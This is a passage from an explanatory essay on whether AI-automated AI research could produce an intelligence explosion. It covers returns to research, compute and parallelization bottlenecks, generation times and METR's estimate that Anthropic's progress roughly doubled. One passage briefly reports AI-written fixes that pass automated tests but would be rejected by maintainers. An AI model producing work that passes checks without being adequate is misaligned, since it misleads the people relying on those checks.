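Naam is therefore probably right that the loop, as measured so far, doesn't sustain itself. But he also asks the larger question of whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, and a measurement made while people still do much of the work is weak evidence about that. Naam says that he could be wrong, that better data are needed, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

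### Cheaper researchers or more capable ones

Tadepalli avoids assuming full automation by estimating two kinds of return, both of which must exceed 1. Efficiency returns measure how quickly AI gets cheaper at research tasks it can already do. His central estimate for these is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. That estimate depends on counting only staff as research input. It would be about 0.84 if inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

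Capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead:

1. Since 2023, the length of task that leading systems can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days.
2. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.
3. He estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks from the 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. On that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.
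4. He adjusts for how far rapid progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others.

The resulting capability return is about 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. AI seems to be taking over new tasks more than fast enough, so the likelier obstacle is that its efficiency on tasks it can already do isn't improving fast enough. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

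That ranking is informative, but it relies heavily on treating a task's length as its difficulty. A system that can finish a month of well-defined programming may still be bad at deciding which questions are worth a month of work. If AI takes over the long tasks but people still have to supply the judgement, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than the time horizons suggest. The estimate also depends on the pattern in 96 timed tasks holding for projects much longer than any of them.

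### What would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be to measure how quickly leading AI systems are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. AI companies could publish much of what researchers need, including how much computing power they used to train recent models and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There are no public data on the share spent on running those systems.

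Staff, chips and AI ability have all grown together, so their effects would be hard to separate even with perfect records. An experiment could separate them. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, and point out that AI researchers would be cheaper to use than people.

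A version designed to estimate $r$ would keep the chips for experiments fixed and give some teams four times as many AI researchers as others. Each team would start with the same model and try to reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed set of scores. The larger teams should progress twice as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as fast if it is 1, and about seven times as fast if it is 1.4. Even a fairly small experiment could distinguish these values.

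Estimating $\beta$ would take longer because the teams would have to keep working through several doublings of efficiency. If the percentage rate of progress halves with each doubling while the team stays the same size, $\beta$ is 1. If it falls by about 29 percent with each doubling, $\beta$ is 0.5. The experiment would then give both exponents, not only their ratio.

The teams would have to start from software that experts had already improved as far as they could. Otherwise, the AI researchers would mostly collect easy gains that people had left behind. The teams would also have to improve the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at half its capacity. AI might quickly double the code's speed, but it could never double it again.

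Experiments on small models will overestimate $r$ if improvements found that way often don't work on the largest models. This is the hardest thing to test, because it requires enough computing power to train a leading model, which only a few companies have.

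## Can computing power, hard tasks or time stop the loop?

If improvements that work on small models often fail on large ones, AI researchers would have to test their ideas on large models too, which takes many chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers could end up waiting for the same machines. The returns to research effort, $r$, don't capture this problem, because the condition $r > 1$ assumes that only research labour is scarce.

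Two other bottlenecks could have the same effect. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as training a large model, may take months no matter how many researchers there are.

### Researchers and experiments

Improving AI software takes both thinking and experiments, and to some extent one can replace the other. Researchers who think harder can choose more informative experiments or run them on a smaller scale. Economists measure how far this goes with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments on. If it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress.

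With equal weight on computing power $K$ and labour $L$, the standard formula for research effort $F$ is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The table shows how research effort changes if the number of researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. The equal weights are only for illustration.

| $\sigma$ | With 1,000 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
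|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, the gain from adding researchers without more computing power has a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. At an elasticity of 0.9, a thousandfold increase in researchers still yields about half the gain it would at 1.

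Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the growth equation. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that $r$ exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra labour can't produce an explosion, which would instead require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

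The data for estimating $\sigma$ are 27 yearly observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to a researcher's salary. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that is evidence that they could substitute computing for researchers. The estimate of $\sigma$ is the percentage by which computing per employee rose for each 1 percent rise in salaries relative to the price of computing. It was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

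This version treats a calculation in 2014 and one in 2024 as equally useful for research. But if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, their progress depends on how many experiments of that size a company can run. When Whitfill and Wu used this measure, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

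The same history can support opposite answers. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, so that an experiment at the leading scale costs ten times more. Meanwhile, companies shift their spending from salaries to computing, as they did over this period. Measured by the price of each calculation, they are spending more on something that has become cheaper, which suggests that they are choosing it in place of labour. Measured by the price of a leading-scale experiment, they are spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it makes the experiment and the leading training run cheaper in the same proportion.

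Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing each company used for research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. So in their data, the number of leading-scale experiments a company can run never changes, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

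The first estimate has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed it. It also depends on how the researchers calculate the price of computing. One alternative lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes, although the researchers describe the results as qualitatively similar.

Nobody yet knows whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop. The answer depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest ones were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But a single gain like this would only postpone the shortage of computing power. To avoid it for good, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that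 developers can already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve their methods.

About half the runs in Tadepalli's simulations ended in an explosion, but his model leaves out this bottleneck. The only computing power it includes is what runs the AI researchers.

### When a tenth of the work stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over steps that used to fill 90 of them. If AI does those steps ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes about five times as fast. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does them instantly, the other steps still take 10 days, and the whole project is only ten times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$,

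$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. To make the whole project 100 times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 99 percent of the work.

The limit is less strict if the remaining tasks are slow only for lack of staff, because people who used to do the other nine-tenths can move to them. Abundant work on the automated tasks may also partly make up for scarce work on the rest. With the value that Tadepalli uses for this effect, unlimited AI labour on nine-tenths of the tasks could raise total research about 370-fold. Without this effect, the gain would be tenfold. Extra people won't help if the last tenth consists of waiting for a training run to finish.

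The slow share can also shrink. If it halves every year, the maximum speed-up doubles every year, from 10 times to 20 to 40. So whether hard tasks stop an explosion depends on both how many there are today and how quickly AI takes them over.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this race across several kinds of research, including software and hardware. Advances in one field help the others, which creates one feedback loop, and higher economic output pays for more research, which creates a second. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

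In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches infinity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

That condition matters more than the six-year figure. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest. The simulation also assumes the full automation of software research, which a sceptic is likely to doubt. Davidson and colleagues have shown that hard tasks needn't prevent an explosion, but not that automation will be fast enough to overcome them.

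Including hardware also changes which explosion is under discussion, because the stock of chips can now grow, which would relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a March 2025 note that drew on work by two of the same economists, gave rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. If these judgements are right, the loops most likely to keep going are also the slowest. This makes some sense, since a company can build a second chip factory without discovering anything new, but construction takes time.

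### Too many researchers at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time is also limited. The growth equation accounts for duplicated effort through the exponent $\lambda$, but it still implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do a year's work in ten minutes.

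Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can start on the next. Many AI experiments also have steps that must run in order, because later calculations depend on earlier results. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each one still takes just as long.

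Useful research effort is therefore the smaller of two quantities: the effort available, and the effort that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual model still holds.
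- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

In this model an $r$ above 1 is still necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

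Hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when adding agents stops helping.

### Growth in steps

Each improved AI system takes time to build, however well researchers work together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that when research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. In the same model, an entire industry can sustain the loop through shared improvements even when no single company could, much as Hanson argued.

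This delay is central to Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as though every discovery immediately made all the AI researchers better. In practice, a better system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one loop the generation time. It can be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for training a new model, or decades for replacing the technology that prints chips.

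Let $T_n$ be the time taken by the $n$th trip round the loop, and $A_n$ the system's ability at the end of it. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ add up to a finite total.
2. Ability $A_n$ eventually passes every finite level.

If the times the trips take don't add up to a finite total, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount of ability, so it is still finite on that date.

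Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, although the first million take only about 14 years.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In the model, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time the next one takes. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Chalmers's later example, so infinitely many fit into four years.

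Like that example, the model assumes that every step needs the same amount of thinking and that nothing else takes time. Ord reports that Hans Moravec later relaxed the requirement that speed double repeatedly. The model still reaches infinity in a finite time if the speed of the $n$th generation grows in proportion to $n^2$, but not if it grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose a doubling can never take less than some minimum time. In the table, the doubling times follow Solomonoff's series until they reach that minimum, and then stay constant.

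| Shortest possible doubling | A thousandfold increase | A millionfold increase | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | Never |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years | Never |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years | Never |

Any minimum generation time, however short, removes the infinity, and growth settles into a steady exponential. But a minimum of one month delays the thousandfold increase by only about four months. Showing that generation times can't fall to zero therefore refutes the infinity, but not the claim that years of progress could happen in months.

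A longer minimum is a more serious obstacle. In Chan and colleagues' example of an explosion, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. If each doubling needed its own three-month training run, progress could never exceed 1.5 times its initial speed. To reach ten times the initial speed, each run would have to deliver nearly seven doublings, making every new model about 100 times as efficient as the one before.

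Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of this delay by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the slower parts of the process stay the same. For example, an AI agent could repeatedly redesign the software around a model, but the gains would probably be limited unless the model itself also changed.

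### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can keep speeding up even when every generation takes the same time, if each generation multiplies ability by more than the last one did. Suppose each generation takes a year, and the first four multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, for a total of 32,768 times the starting level after four years. The percentage growth rate rises every year, so growth is faster than exponential, but ability is still finite at every date.

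In the growth equation, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity. Once the loop takes time, Ord shows that growth of this kind normally doesn't.

Whether the mathematics reaches infinity is also a poor guide to how dramatic the growth would be. Two of Ord's examples show this if we start ability $A$ at 1 and measure time in years. In the first, the $n$th trip takes $1/n$ of a year and multiplies ability by $2^A$. Ability never reaches infinity, but after four trips, or about two years, it is a number with 620 digits. In the second, the $n$th trip takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only $1/n$ to ability. Ability reaches infinity after about a century, but after 19 years and a billion trips it has risen only to about 22.

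Measurements can't show which kind of growth is under way, because whether ability becomes infinite depends on every future trip round the loop. Suppose ability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points. Ability then increases about 300-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite. The first three months could look the same under hyperbolic growth, which does reach infinity. Weak returns now don't rule out infinity either, since stronger growth later could make up for them.

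Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that progress might meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration today but not later, because the strength of the feedback can change as AI improves. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He thinks researchers should also look at how those returns are changing and how far generation times can fall, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

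People can still observe whether a year's worth of progress has started to take a month, even if they can't know how long that pace will last. Ord warns that AI progress could be dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate, for instance if it became ten times as fast and then stayed at that speed. A company three months behind its rival would then be behind by an amount of progress that used to take two and a half years.

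If people still had to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, that would prevent a runaway, but progress could still become ten times as fast, which is the pace Ord warns about.

### Physical ceilings

Physics limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum. That leaves room for almost 18 doublings in energy efficiency before engineers reach the limit, and better software could do more with each operation.

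Growth could stop much earlier. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip might fall far short of the physical limit, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. More energy wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because our solar system has only one star and expanding to others would be slow.

Training data might run short sooner than any of these. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can get around this by learning from their own successful attempts at problems. Biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments. An explosion could therefore stall in some fields while it continues in others. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems excel at tasks whose results nobody can score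 cleanly.

Growth must stop somewhere, but this is a weak objection unless sceptics have a reason to think it will stop after a few doublings rather than dozens. Defenders who claim that an explosion would end in machines close to perfect rationality also need an estimate of where growth will stop. Ord notes that it might instead stop because of some limitation in the AI system that began the process. Two projects that started with different systems could then end up at very different levels.

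## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of these limits would matter only after AI had taken over nearly all AI research. That hasn't happened, but AI companies now use their own systems for enough of this work that people can look for Good's feedback loop in real data.

It helps to ask separately how much of the work AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether faster research produces AI that speeds it up further. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and hardly speed up, if writing code wasn't what limited the pace of its research. It could also become twice as fast and then stay at that speed for years.

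### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on a securities filing. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and had passed 80 percent by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The May figure counts only code merged into Anthropic's codebase, not drafts that engineers discarded.

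Code is only part of research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement).

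By these ratings, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic drew the sample and used its own models to rate it, so the level could easily be wrong. The trend is more believable, because a rater that is always too generous would still detect a rise. Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor measures like these.

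OpenAI reports similarly wide use. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, the company says it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", and that agents able to run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. The statement includes no estimate of the speed-up. In July, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in computing power for internal coding, but this measures how much AI the company uses, not how much it benefits. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

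At Anthropic, people still mostly decide what to work on. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

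There are early signs that Claude's judgement is improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best of April 2026. The increase shows progress on a skill that many people expect to remain human for longest, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

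### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on speed comes from METR. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and forecasts for a future model.

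METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

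Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The scores are also nearing the limit of what the benchmarks can measure.

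Unreleased internal models make it much harder to believe that AI progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

METR's conclusion also seems to have surprised its own team. Mowshowitz reports that the team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is mildly reassuring, because the evaluators are less likely to have found what they were hoping to find.

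### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but says this is substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

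If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the speed of progress, measured proportionally, then AI alone makes progress $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure from METR's estimates. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the lower and upper values that METR considers plausible.

AI progress can speed up without automation. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The introduction of reasoning models can't explain the doubling, because METR compares the past year with a period when they were already arriving. Another new technique could still explain some of the latest speed-up.

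Outsiders can't check METR's attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are the figures an economist would need to estimate $r$.

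METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. The doubling is therefore a serious estimate by informed outsiders, and the 80 percent is their educated guess.

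Anthropic had given a more cautious account in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The document's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording wasn't false, but it left readers with the wrong impression, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

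The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

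### Why output grows faster than progress

Anthropic's figures for output have risen much more than its pace of progress.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | More than 45-fold | 2024 |
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold | 2024 |
| Staff members' estimates of their own output, March 2026 | About 4-fold | Working without AI |
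| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks, year to October 2026 | About 2-fold | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The two figures for code may measure slightly different things. If they don't, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and nobody has suggested that AI progress increased as much. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

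Some of the extra output is work that people wouldn't have done without AI. In an earlier internal study, Anthropic found that 27 percent of Claude-assisted work was of this kind, including convenient dashboards and exploratory projects that weren't worth doing by hand. Such work can be useful, but it adds less than the tasks people would have done anyway. AI-written code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automated tests on a standard benchmark.

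The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they could have done without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. These are fair questions, given Anthropic's record. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic report was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

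Even if every researcher at Anthropic really became four times as productive, slower steps could limit the company's progress. Anthropic expects human review to become one of those steps if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the gap between output and progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. The argument runs as follows:

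1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only software has sped up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total. (This is the result if software used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress.) Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power hasn't sped up, the gain in research labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or about 4 to 9 times.
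3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

A tenfold gain in this sense is like each researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. It is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

The result depends mostly on the second step. The required gain would be only 2.5 to 4.3 times if labour counted for three-quarters of software progress instead of half, but 16 to 81 times if it counted for a quarter. Nobody knows how well thinking can replace experiments, so the tenfold figure is an inference from a model, and informal self-reports can do little to confirm it.

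### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

Good's loop needs more than a machine that gets better. The machine also has to get better at making improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, express the difference in a simple equation:

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k, \Phi_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is version $k$ of whatever is being improved, such as a model or the software around it, and $\Phi_k$ is the feedback on how well it works. $I_k$ is the "improver", the process that proposes, tests and applies changes. If $X$ gets better while $I$ stays the same, the system improves without getting better at improving. In recursive self-improvement, $I$ gets better too.

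Many systems meet the weaker condition. For example, in a method called STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and developers train it on the attempts that succeeded. They can repeat this many times to improve the model's reasoning, but the training recipe remains the one its designers wrote. Simply asking a model to correct its own answers is less reliable and can make them worse unless something identifies the errors correctly.

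Self-modifying agents come closer to Good's idea. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. After 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard set of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 percent. Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. But the underlying language model and the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further did not change.

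In an earlier and more direct test of self-improvement, in 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote an "improver", a program that used a language model to improve other programs, then had it improve itself. With GPT-4, the revised improver did better on new problems over a few rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse. So an improver can improve itself, at least briefly, if the model behind it is good enough. Neither experiment shows gains that keep growing from one generation to the next.

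Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed improver can also produce better and better agents, so a rising score doesn't show that the ability to improve is growing. A cleaner test would give the first and latest improvers the same new program and computing budget. If the latest raises the program's score by 15 points and the first by 10, the ability to improve has grown. If this margin keeps widening over many generations, that ability is compounding.

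For a whole company, the corresponding question is whether the pace keeps rising. A year at about double the old pace could be the start of a runaway or a single step up, and METR's estimate can't show which because it covers the year as a whole. Even if the pace only stayed doubled, that would show some feedback. If the 2.4-fold yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies used to sustain software progress at its old rate, research effort would have to grow about 5.8-fold a year to sustain twice that rate. If hiring doesn't speed up, AI would have to multiply each researcher's output by a further 2.4 every year to keep the pace from falling.

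Cunningham and colleagues and Naam have estimated the loop's strength directly, and both still put it below the threshold at which it would sustain itself. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching that threshold. METR found nothing that was clearly about to stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the details. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

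### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before the speed-up that METR measured. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from the wider industry and non-profit organisations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what risks and rules would follow.

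Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would come next and when. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected the most capable research systems to remain largely inside companies or governments.

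The split between companies and universities could mean that people inside the companies know more, or that people who expect an explosion are more likely to work there. We can't tell which from the interviews, and the sample isn't representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The team found seven of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People with no interest in the idea had little reason to accept. The study is therefore better evidence of how informed people disagree than of how many are on each side.

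### Good's loop without Good's machine

AI now helps to build better AI, and METR's evidence suggests that progress is faster as a result. This is a weaker version of Good's third step, in which machines design better machines. Good and Vinge expected this loop to start with a machine more intelligent than any person, but it seems to have started earlier, with systems that are still worse than Anthropic's staff at deciding which problems matter. Nobody has observed the runaway growth that Good called unquestionable.

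Vinge said one sign of an approaching Singularity would be that research organisations were no longer short of scientists and engineers. That has not happened either, since the leading AI companies have kept hiring quickly. There would be clear evidence of a runaway if a company's progress kept accelerating after it stopped adding people and chips.

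## Where the forecast dates come from

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed changed several well-known forecasts within days. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

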